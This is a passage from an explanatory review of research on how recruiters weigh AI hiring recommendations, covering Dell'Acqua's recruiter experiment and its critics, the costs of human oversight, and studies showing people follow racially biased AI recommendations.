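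Lacroux and Martin Lacroux (2023), in *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection*, likewise report that recruiters followed the algorithm more but said they trusted the human expert more. *Un humain et une IA pour (mieux) présélectionner les candidats ?*, their 2026 article on two experiments, again describes a paradox in which declared trust in AI is low, yet AI affects decisions. An earlier conference paper, *Believing Or Not In Algorithms... ?*, reports the same pattern among 1,100 participants, but it appears to be another version of the 2022 study. All of this work comes from one team, so it should not count as independent replications.

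### How conjoint analysis measures the weight of advice

Recruiters may not know how much weight they give to an algorithm, but researchers can infer it from their choices using choice-based conjoint analysis. The researchers describe each candidate by a few attributes, such as a colleague's recommendation, an algorithm's score and the candidate's gender, vary these independently, and repeatedly ask recruiters whom they would choose. If recruiters keep picking the candidate the colleague prefers, even when the algorithm's score is lower, they must be giving more weight to the colleague's advice.

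In the usual statistical model, each attribute adds something to a candidate's attractiveness, *U*. The probability that a recruiter chooses candidate A over candidate B is then:

P(A) = e^(*U*A) / (e^(*U*A) + e^(*U*B))

The researcher finds the values that best reproduce the choices. In an invented example, moving from the worst to the best recommendation by a colleague adds 2.0 to *U*, moving from the lowest to the highest algorithm score adds 1.2, and gender adds nothing. A candidate with the best recommendation and the lowest score has a *U* of 2.0, and one with the worst recommendation and the highest score has a *U* of 1.2. Recruiters would choose the first candidate about 69% of the time. The colleague's share of the total weight is 2.0 divided by 3.2, or 62.5%, and the algorithm's is 37.5%.

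These shares depend on the range of values the researcher includes. If the example used only the upper half of the algorithm's scores, and every point counted equally, the algorithm's contribution would fall to 0.6 and its share to 23%, even though the recruiters' opinion of the algorithm had not changed.

Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020), in *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, used this method with 135 recruitment professionals, who each made 20 choices about hiring a pharmacologist. The recruiters were willing to accept a lower algorithm score if a human co-worker gave the candidate the highest recommendation. Neither the candidate's sex nor the recruiter's affected the decision. The result on the candidate's sex is weak evidence about real hiring, because recruiters who see sex vary over 20 choices may guess that the researchers are studying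 it.

In this conjoint study, recruiters favoured the human adviser, a preference the French experiments did not clearly show. This may be because a conjoint task makes the trade-off obvious, so recruiters can adopt a deliberate rule, such as putting colleagues first. When recruiters read two résumés alongside a recommendation, the recommendation may affect what they notice even if they do not intend to give it any weight.

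### A test with more equal advisers

The human adviser in the French experiments had an advantage in reputation. The company had hired through the agency head before, while HR Predict came from an unknown start-up. Recruiters might have trusted an established software company more than an unknown consultant.

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, compared human and machine advice on more equal terms. They told participants that the advice came either from Julia Schmid, a recruiter, or from AI-Hire, a software program, both new to the company. In the experiment with 242 HR employees, a little over half of whom worked in selection or recruiting, each participant judged 16 résumés and had at most 45 seconds for each. Half of the candidates met the criteria, and 75% of the advice was correct. A control group received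 no advice.

The source of the advice made no significant difference to the employees' accuracy, their confidence or their rating of the advice, which combined trust and usefulness. They were right 67.0% of the time with advice from the colleague, 68.1% with advice from the AI and 68.2% with no advice. In a parallel experiment with 370 students, the students were slightly more accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for factors such as attitudes to AI and professional experience.

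Whether the advice was correct mattered much more. Employees were right on 71.4% of résumés when the advice was correct but on only 55.9% when it was wrong, well below what the control group achieved without advice. They overrode about 35% of all recommendations, rejecting 28.6% of the correct ones and 55.9% of the wrong ones, and only about 39% of their overrides were correct. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time instead of about 67.5%.

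The HR employees followed too much bad advice and rejected too much good advice, whether they thought a person or software had given it. They rated advice they had followed about equally highly whether it was right or wrong, so the ratings partly reflected their agreement with it. This may be why trust was little help. Cecil and colleagues' result also gives reason to doubt that recruiters generally prefer human advice. Their preference may depend on who the human is and on the software's reputation.

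### How the experiments differ from recruiters' work

All these experiments used fictitious candidates, and in the résumé experiments the "algorithm" was a label on advice that the researchers had written or assigned. Recruiters could not learn from months of use where the advice tended to fail. In the 2022 French study, 63.1% of participants had never used such software and only 5% used it regularly. The study appeared that July, a few months before ChatGPT was released, so its participants probably thought of algorithms differently from recruiters who now use a language model every day.

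The task in the French studies also differed from recruiters' usual work. Participants chose between two résumés and had to answer questions that checked their attention. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranking relies on it far more than these participants relied on advice. But a working recruiter can phone a candidate or ask a colleague, which could reveal mistakes that the participants had no way to find. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect at work.

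Participants faced no consequences for choosing badly, as Oberst and colleagues acknowledge of their own scenario. The experiments therefore cannot show whether being held accountable for a poor hire would make recruiters more careful or more inclined to follow the advice.

Some experiments with people who are not recruiters avoid part of this artificiality. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used real advice from a Google language model and paid its 752 online participants for accuracy. They judged each candidate before and after seeing the advice, which showed directly whether they changed their minds. They also knew they had one piece of information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning made them trust it more but use their extra information less. The résumés, however, consisted of only a few numerical ratings.

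People can also prefer to make a decision themselves without preferring human advice. In an online experiment by Kübler and colleagues (2022), participants who played managers generally chose to make hiring decisions themselves rather than delegate them to an algorithm. A recruiter with the same preference might insist on making the final choice and still follow an algorithm's score.

### What recruiters expected of AI in 2025 and 2026

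The surveys of AI adoption are weak evidence of trust, because an employer may require recruiters to use software they would not have chosen. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) gathered more direct evidence for *Voice AI in Firms* by asking recruiters at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, to predict how AI interviewers would perform. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that most of the recruiters expected the AI interviewers to do worse than human interviewers, or no better, at recommending, engaging and retaining staff.

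The researchers then compared these forecasts with results for 70,000 applicants, whom they randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Interviews led by AI produced 12% more job offers, so the recruiters had underestimated the AI on this measure. But they were judging an interviewer, and might view software that scores candidates differently. They also all worked with one firm, and some may have seen the voice agent as a competitor for their jobs.

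The 15 recruiters interviewed by Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026) for *AI no matter what?* were more ambivalent about AI in personnel selection than those forecasts suggest. Their attitudes depended on the benefits and risks they saw, their trust in the system and the context in which they would use it. Transparency was central to that trust. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that when recruiters are asked in general whether they trust AI, their answers will depend on which use they have in mind.

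## Whether better AI makes recruiters less attentive

More accurate software should lead to better hiring decisions, unless recruiters respond by checking it less. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans raised this possibility in 2020. Stanford HAI's summary of their work, *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, gives the example of human resource managers who put less effort into finding outstanding candidates when they can rely on AI.

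In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School modeled the idea mathematically and tested it on recruiters. He concluded that recruiters who worked with a good AI judged applicants less accurately than those who worked with a weaker one. This early result is still widely cited, but the paper's tables only partly support it.

### How better software could lead to worse decisions

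In the model, every candidate is either good or bad. The software gives each one a signal, *s*, between 0 and 1, and a high signal suggests a good candidate. The software's precision, *a*, determines how much the signal reveals. The probability density of *s* is *a* · *s*^(*a* − 1) for a good candidate and *a* · (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1) for a bad one. When *a* is 1, good and bad candidates are equally likely to get any given signal, so the signal doesn't help tell them apart. As *a* rises, good candidates' signals gather near 1 and bad candidates' signals near 0.

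If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal *s* is good is:

*P* = *s*^(*a* − 1) / (*s*^(*a* − 1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1))

The recruiter can follow the software for free or check the candidate at a cost, *C*. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A check always reveals the truth, so checking is worth 1 − *C*. If *P* is the chance that the candidate is good, hiring without a check is worth *P* and rejecting without one is worth 1 − *P*. Checking is therefore the best choice only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the recruiter checks candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%, and follows the software on the rest.

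All mistakes occur among the unchecked candidates. Let *t* be the signal at which *P* reaches 80%, which means odds of four to one. Then:

*t*/(1 − *t*) = 4^(1/(*a* − 1))

A bad candidate gets a signal above *t*, and is hired, with probability (1 − *t*)^*a*. A good candidate gets a signal below 1 − *t*, and is rejected, with the same probability, so this is also the overall error rate. At *a* = 2, for example, *t* is 0.8 and the error rate is 0.2², or 4%.

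| Precision (*a*) | Software alone is right | Candidates left unchecked | Errors among the unchecked | Errors among all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 61% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

As the software improves, the recruiter leaves more candidates unchecked, but mistakes among them become rarer. Between *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 2, the unchecked share quadruples while the error rate within it falls only from 14% to 10%, so total errors rise. When *a* exceeds about 2.5, the software improves faster than checking declines, and total errors fall again.

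The recruiter in this model is neither lazy nor biased. With useless software, the recruiter checks every candidate and gets every decision right, but each check subtracts 0.2 from the recruiter's payoff, leaving 0.8 per candidate. At *a* = 2, the recruiter checks only 60% of candidates and gets 96% of decisions right, for a payoff of 0.84. The better software therefore benefits the recruiter but harms an employer that cares only about the decisions.

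### Why the result depends on nearly perfect checks

The error rate in the first row is zero only because Dell'Acqua assumes that checks never fail. He acknowledges that this is a simplification and says that with imperfect checks, accuracy would still fall before rising, but in a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one.

Suppose instead that a check gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the software suggested, and still costs 0.2. The recruiter then checks only when the software's confidence is below 60%. The error rate rises from 20% with useless software to 25% at *a* = 1.5, then falls to 20% at *a* = 2 and to about 13% when the software alone is right 85% of the time. Better software still does harm in this example, but only when it is not much better than a coin toss.

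The effort a check takes, *C*, matters too. Dell'Acqua's experiment used one tool that was right about 75% of the time (*a* = 2) and another that was right about 85% of the time (*a* = 2.74). With perfect checks and *C* = 0.2, the model predicts error rates of 4.0% and 4.1%, a difference too small for any experiment of this size to detect. With *C* = 0.1, the better tool leads to more errors (1.6% against 1.0%), and with *C* = 0.3, it leads to fewer (7.1% against 9.0%).

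The assumption that checks are perfect also explains a second theorem in the paper, that algorithm aversion makes joint decisions more accurate. A recruiter who treats the 85% tool as if it were the 75% tool checks 53% of candidates instead of 32%, and errors fall from 4.1% to 1.2%. In the model, unnecessary checks take effort but never overturn a correct recommendation. A real recruiter who trusts a tool too little may replace its right answers with wrong ones.

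Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, changed a different assumption. In their model, people choose how thoroughly to investigate, and the effort required depends on how much uncertainty they remove. They proved that when there are only two possibilities, such as a suitable and an unsuitable candidate, AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions. Dell'Acqua's dip therefore requires checking to be all or nothing and to take a fixed amount of effort.

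When there are three or more possibilities, better AI can again make decisions worse. In Chen and colleagues' medical example, software perfectly identifies severe cases. Treatment would slightly help a third of the remaining patients and harm the other two thirds. The doctor used to run tests that helped to tell them apart, but with the software, testing is no longer worthwhile, so the doctor treats none of them. The quality of decisions falls by 17.6%, although the doctor is better off after counting the cost of testing. Software that picked out brilliant applicants might similarly lead a recruiter to stop looking for merely good ones.

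*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time to divide among projects, and finds that better AI can reduce total output only if the worker overrates it. If the worker judges the AI correctly, better AI always raises output, because the worker spends less time on each project and completes more of them. If the worker underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. Qi and Wang measure total output, while Dell'Acqua measures accuracy per candidate, so a recruiter who made slightly more mistakes but filled many more vacancies could look worse in Dell'Acqua's model and better in Qi and Wang's.

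### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew which decisions were right. Few hiring studies have such a clear standard. The recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, so he could record their clicks as well as their time.

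He randomly assigned each recruiter to a perfect AI, a good AI (about 85% accurate), a weaker AI (about 75% accurate) or no AI, and told those with AI how accurate it was. The good and weaker AIs came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers built algorithms to predict mathematical ability. The good AI was the best of those algorithms, and the weaker one combined two of middling quality. The perfect AI reported the right answer.

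The recruiters judged four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the next 32, which they judged without feedback. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162. The table's figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without AI plus that tool's estimated effect.

| AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
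|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 53.1% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Good | 73.9% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.9% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The accuracy score combines whether each decision was correct with how confident the recruiter was in it. A correct decision made with extreme confidence scores 10, and a wrong one made with extreme confidence scores 1.

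**Accuracy.** The claim that recruiters did better with the weaker AI is based on this score. The two groups differed by about 0.2 points (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after Dell'Acqua controlled for experience and initial accuracy). How often they made the right decision differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that the good AI made recruiters' decisions worse than the weaker AI did, and better evidence that making the software ten points more accurate brought no clear improvement.

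Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good AI, a large and statistically significant difference. They also clicked slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance.

Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. So there is no clear sign that the good AI made recruiters less attentive, only that the weaker one made them take longer. The model doesn't predict this, because a recruiter without AI should check everyone and so take the longest. Perhaps recruiters with the weaker AI spent the extra time comparing its recommendation with their own opinion.

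**Learning.** The paper's abstract reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from Dell'Acqua's own institute, repeats this. But between the first and second halves of the 32 applications, accuracy rose least with the weaker AI, by 2.7 points, compared with 2.9 with no AI and 3.5 with the good AI. Any learning specific to the weaker AI must have happened during the practice round, for which the paper gives no separate results. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 12.5 seconds more per application than those with no AI in the first half, and 7.8 seconds more in the second.

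About 70% of the recruiters said they had considerable experience in recruitment. These experienced recruiters were right more often with the weaker AI (76.3% of the time) than with the good one (74.2%). Less experienced recruiters did better with the good AI (72.4%) than with the weaker one (70.3%). Experience with AI advice made a similar difference, and recruiters who had it spent the most extra time when they worked with the weaker AI.

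Kaya and Bogers repeat Dell'Acqua's statement that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI. In absolute terms, that is true only of the perfect AI, with which experienced recruiters were right 84.1% of the time and inexperienced ones 86.7%. With the good AI, experienced recruiters improved less than inexperienced ones but were still more accurate. Only 49 recruiters were in the less experienced group, about a dozen for each kind of AI, so a larger study is needed to confirm these differences.

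Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with recruiters, and in 2026 HBS AI Institute was still citing the 2022 working paper.

### Collins's objection

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. Recruiters with the good AI were right 74.4% of the time, while the AI alone was right about 85% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as the AI alone (75.4% against 75%). In his view, the recruiters intervened too much, and employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

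He reads the accuracy figures correctly. He calculated them by assuming Dell'Acqua used a linear regression, and the equation in the paper confirms this. He is less accurate about the preregistration, the plan researchers file before collecting data. He says it highlighted the confidence-based score, but according to the paper, Dell'Acqua registered both measures. Neither claim is easy to verify because the plan was under embargo.

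In the table, recruiters with good AI did slightly better than those without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. This contradicts a popular account of the study that Collins also quotes, from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

The perfect AI provides the clearest support for Collins. Its users knew from their instructions that it had been right in more than 99% of cases, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations and were wrong every time.

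For the other tools, the override formula gives a rough estimate of how many overrides were correct. Recruiters with the good AI overrode about 26% of its recommendations and were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the tool, which implies that only about 30% of their overrides were correct. They needed 50% to match the tool's accuracy. The estimate is close to the 39% that Cecil and colleagues found among HR employees.

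The same calculation for the weaker AI gives about 50%. These recruiters overrode 47% of recommendations, so if half of those overrides were right, they corrected almost 24 of the roughly 25 mistakes the tool made per 100 applications. People who were right on 72% of applications without help are unlikely to have caught 95% of a tool's errors. The estimate is approximate because the figures are adjusted averages, but the paper's measure of following the AI may also be something other than plain agreement with it. Collins's main point doesn't depend on this measure, only on the accuracy of the recruiters and the tools.

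Collins's second objection is that the instructions described the two AIs differently, which the paper's appendix confirms. Recruiters with the good AI read that it had been performing "very well", had made "a few mistakes" and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. For the weaker AI, the instructions said "well", "some mistakes" and "large majority". The percentages also differed, but Collins doubts that recruiters react much to the difference between 75% and 85%, and suspects that the words may have mattered more. If so, an employer could use the better tool and keep its recruiters alert by describing it more cautiously.

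Recruiters could learn little else about the tools from the practice round. In eight applications, the weaker tool would make two mistakes on average and the good one 1.2, so many recruiters could not have told the tools apart by their performance. Researchers could settle the question by giving different groups the same tool with different descriptions. Collins thinks a repeat of the experiment would be more likely to reproduce the difference in time than the difference in accuracy.

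Dell'Acqua and Collins can both be partly right, because recruiters can put in too little effort and still rely too little on the software. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this combination in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. A recruiter who skims a résumé and then overrules the software on a first impression would make both mistakes.

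In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that radiologists and baggage screeners also overrule good advice from AI. They make better decisions with AI than without it, but still do worse than the AI alone. It suggests that people override AI partly because they feel responsible for the decision.

### What recruiters may know that the software doesn't

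Collins's conclusion applies most clearly to tasks where the person has nothing to add, and Dell'Acqua's task was close to that. The recruiters saw only the application, couldn't phone anyone, and were told to consider only mathematical skill. When filling an ordinary vacancy, a recruiter may know that the last two people left because of the night shifts, or that the hiring manager's written requirements are out of date. An override based on such information could be right even if the software is better than the recruiter at assessing résumés.

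People must also combine their extra information well with the software's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional radiologists. Background information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but AI predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

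That second mistake leads to double counting. A recruiter may be impressed by an applicant's degree and then treat a high score as further evidence, even though the score is high because of the same degree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which the AI always helps if it and the person share little information. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI does more harm than good, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. In this model, a recruiter who reads the same résumés as the software does better with the more capable tool, contrary to Dell'Acqua's model.

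Recent evidence is against the idea that recruiters also get more than software does from the same material, for example by noticing enthusiasm in an interview. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assess about 1,000 interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' of whether applicants had found a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer tended to influence how they judged the later ones.

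This result weakens the case for letting recruiters overrule an interview score on instinct. It is less informative about the value of what they know from outside the interview, because Avery and colleagues measured success in the labour market generally, not performance in a particular team. Employers' records of managers' exceptions to job-test results provide a closer test of such knowledge.

### Paying for attention when mistakes are rare

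Even when recruiters can improve on an AI's recommendations, they need a reason to keep checking them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping employees vigilant becomes more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that when AI output is almost always correct, employees who review it are unlikely to find anything wrong, so an employer must pay them more to keep making the effort.

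Finding each mistake costs more as the software becomes more accurate. A two-minute check by a recruiter who earns $40 an hour costs $1.33. If the software is wrong on 25% of applications and checks find every mistake, the employer pays about $5 per mistake found. At an error rate of 15% it pays about $9, and at 1% about $133. Whether $133 is too much depends on what the mistake would have cost. The employer sets the budget for checks, but much of the cost of a mistake falls on the rejected applicant.

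Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, so that people know where to check for mistakes, rather than AI that is worse across the board. A tool that erred mainly on candidates with career breaks would be easier to supervise than one that made the same number of mistakes at random.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* goes further and recommends automating the cases in which the AI is confident. But people may also need protection from the AI's influence in the remaining cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One kind of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but did not clearly raise it where the model was wrong. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's score may therefore matter most for applicants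 the AI is unsure about.

Closer supervision does not reliably help recruiters catch the AI's mistakes. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when their use of it was visible, and took about 10% longer to respond. But their choices were no better than if they had chosen the extra recommendations to override at random. As with the extra seconds in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the longer response times showed that people were behaving differently, but not that they were finding more of the AI's mistakes.

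Seeing the AI fail may restore a recruiter's attention. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking. Other interviewees deliberately checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low. Recruiters rarely see the AI's errors, because they usually don't find out when a candidate was wrongly rejected. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment worked for only about an hour, so it can't show how months of apparently faultless recommendations affect attention or the skills that some recruiters say they are losing.

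## How biased recommendations change people's choices

Hiring software that is right 85% of the time may still make most of its mistakes at the expense of one group of applicants. Many employers rely on human reviewers to correct a tool that favours people for their race or sex instead of their qualifications. In experiments so far, reviewers mostly followed a biased tool when candidates were equally good, and corrected only part of the bias when they could compare the tool's scores with candidates' qualifications.

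### An experiment with racially biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 528 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant chose candidates for four imaginary vacancies, which were drawn from a set of 16 occupations. Some participants saw only high-status jobs that paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The others saw only low-status jobs that paid $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher.

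For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. The fifth man was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant had chosen either two white men and one man from the other group, or one white man and two men from the other group.

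The four main candidates were about equally good. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, 40 other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings.

The researchers also simulated the AI, which marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. Participants handled the first vacancy without it. They then saw three kinds of recommendation in random order:

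- **Neutral** recommendations favoured one white candidate and one of the others.
- **Severely biased** recommendations favoured both men from one group and neither from the other.
- **Moderately biased** recommendations favoured one group most of the time.

Wilson and colleagues set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models preferred white candidates. For high-status jobs, the rate was 83.5% against Black candidates, 76.5% against Asian candidates and 61% against Hispanic candidates. They took the method from an earlier audit, in which the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time (University of Washington, 2024). Some participants saw these rates reversed, with the AI favouring non-white candidates.

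Participants chose the unqualified man in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%, which suggests that many were reading quickly. The researchers dropped these trials. They dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended candidates, which left 1,526.

### How far the AI moved their choices

The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one other.

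| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favoured the others | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without AI, participants' choices for high-status jobs were almost perfectly balanced. Severely biased recommendations shifted those choices by about 40 percentage points in the direction of the bias. The pattern did not differ significantly between Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates.

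Biased recommendations are a much better explanation for the change than practice or tiredness. Those could in principle explain it, because the vacancy without AI always came first, but participants still chose evenly when they saw neutral recommendations among the later vacancies.

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations on average. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates 73.7% of the time and participants favoured them 75.0% of the time. These averages do not prove that people followed each recommendation, but the results for severe bias suggest that most did.

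The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the interviews went to white men, because participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates and the bias could affect only one of those places. When the AI severely favoured white men for high-status jobs, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each of the others about 55%. Without AI, all four had a chance of about 75%. The gap is still a large disadvantage for equally qualified people. If the employer had interviewed only two candidates, following the AI would have excluded one group altogether.

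In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that the AI threatened participants' ability to make their own decisions. They assume that people relied on their own beliefs and values when choosing without AI, so they take the shift from 49.3% to 90.4% as a measure of how strongly the AI displaced those beliefs. But participants may have split evenly between equal candidates because they had no firm preference to displace. Participants kept full discretion, since they could override any recommendation, but apparently saw little reason to use it.

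### People who had a low opinion of the recommendations

After the task, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. About 8% rated the quality as poor, and 15% said the recommendations were not important. Both groups still changed their choices when the AI was severely biased, but by very different amounts.

| Participants' rating | Direction of the severe bias | Change from choices without AI |
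|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Against white candidates for high-status jobs | 44.6 points |
| Not important | In line with stereotypes | 4 points on average |
| Not important | Against stereotypes | 49.3 points on average |

Recommendations biased in line with stereotypes favoured white men for high-status jobs and the other candidates for low-status jobs. People who called the recommendations unimportant almost entirely resisted this bias. But when the recommendations were equally biased in the opposite direction, these people followed the bias as much as those who considered the recommendations important.

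Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias was more obvious when it matched stereotypes. A participant who sees AI reject both Black candidates for a management job may recognise a familiar form of discrimination. If the AI rejects both white candidates, the participant may assume that it has found some difference in their résumés.

In a University of Washington announcement, Wilson summarized the general finding by saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The exception for obvious bias is narrow. Even when the AI showed the stereotypical bias for high-status jobs, participants overall chose mostly white candidates in 90.4% of trials. Only the small group who called the recommendations unimportant clearly resisted this bias.

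The two ratings also measure different things. Calling the recommendations poor expresses an opinion of the software, so it is close to distrust, or at least to low trust. When people call the recommendations unimportant, they are describing their own reliance on them, and in the trials that went against stereotypes they were badly wrong. An employer therefore cannot learn how much recruiters rely on a tool just by asking them.

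These subgroup figures are much less certain than the main results. Of the 528 participants, about 42 rated the quality as poor, and only a quarter of them would have seen any one combination of job status and direction of bias. The 44.6-point change therefore rests on roughly ten people. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory. Participants also gave their ratings after making their choices, so those who had ignored the AI may have called it unimportant for that reason.

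People become warier of an algorithm when they are told it is biased. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* reports three experiments with 1,382 participants. Those who learned that an algorithm led to fewer women or minority candidates being hired thought less of its ability, benevolence and integrity, and were less willing to follow it. Wilson's participants received no such warning and had to work out the bias themselves. Stated willingness to follow a tool is also weaker evidence than an actual choice, as the people who called the AI unimportant showed.

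### Whether recruiters would do the same

These participants were members of the public, although the technology press headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) described them as professionals. When asked about their experience, 39% said they had a small amount in hiring or managing employees, which was the most common answer.

Participants with more of this experience did not clearly choose differently. This gives some reason to doubt that professional recruiters would be unaffected by biased recommendations, but managing a few employees differs from screening applicants for a living. Wilson and colleagues call for studies with experienced recruiters.

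In *Human vs Machine*, 50 HR professionals rated how rational, objective and fair a biased promotion decision was. Those who thought it came from AI endorsed it more than those who thought it came from a person. The result is in the same direction as Wilson's, but the study measured opinions about a promotion rather than hiring choices, and 50 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

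Professionals may also be less neutral to begin with than Wilson's participants were. Macquarie University's *From bias to balance* describes research on disability bias that included an experiment with 238 HR professionals. It explains that managers rely more on stereotypes when a hiring decision is mentally demanding. If recruiters already favour one group, a biased tool may strengthen or offset that preference, depending on which group the tool favours.

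The matched candidates are a more serious obstacle to generalising from Wilson's experiment. Participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, because the men it rejected were no better than the men it recommended. They needed some way to choose between equals, and a green tick was a reasonable one if they assumed the software had looked at qualifications. The experiment therefore shows that people use AI to break ties and that a biased tool can make those choices discriminatory, but not how often people would reject a clearly better candidate because of the tool.

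The experiments by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are more informative on that point, because one résumé was better than the other. Wrong advice from an algorithm raised the share of recruiters who preferred the weaker résumé by about 20 percentage points, half the shift that Wilson found. The studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but it makes sense that advice has less influence when the evidence contradicts it.

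Close decisions are common in recruitment. After a first round of screening, a recruiter may have ten acceptable applicants for five interviews and little to separate them. A biased recommendation could then disadvantage the same group in one vacancy after another without ever leading to a bad hire.

### Whether people copy, correct or amplify bias

Reviewers could copy a tool's bias, correct it, or amplify it by making final decisions that are more biased than the recommendations. Three other experiments had different results, partly because their reviewers received different information and could respond in different ways.

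Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, found that people partly corrected an algorithm's biased scores. The researchers showed 260 German-speaking participants, mostly without HR experience, eight male applicants for each of two technology jobs. Each applicant had a photograph, a short career history and a score out of 100. For half of the participants, the algorithm gave Turkish applicants 10 points fewer than equally qualified German ones. Participants could change any score with a slider.

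People with the biased algorithm changed the scores more. Compared with the unbiased group, they moved the Turkish applicants up by an average of about two points and their German counterparts down by about two, closing about four points of the ten-point gap. They were also dissatisfied with more of the algorithm's final selections (60%, against 50% in the unbiased group), which never included a Turkish applicant.

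When asked directly, only 54 of the 130 people in the biased group (about 42%) said that the algorithm had favoured Germans. Those who had made larger changes to the scores were no more likely to say so. Participants may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing that the errors all affected the same group.

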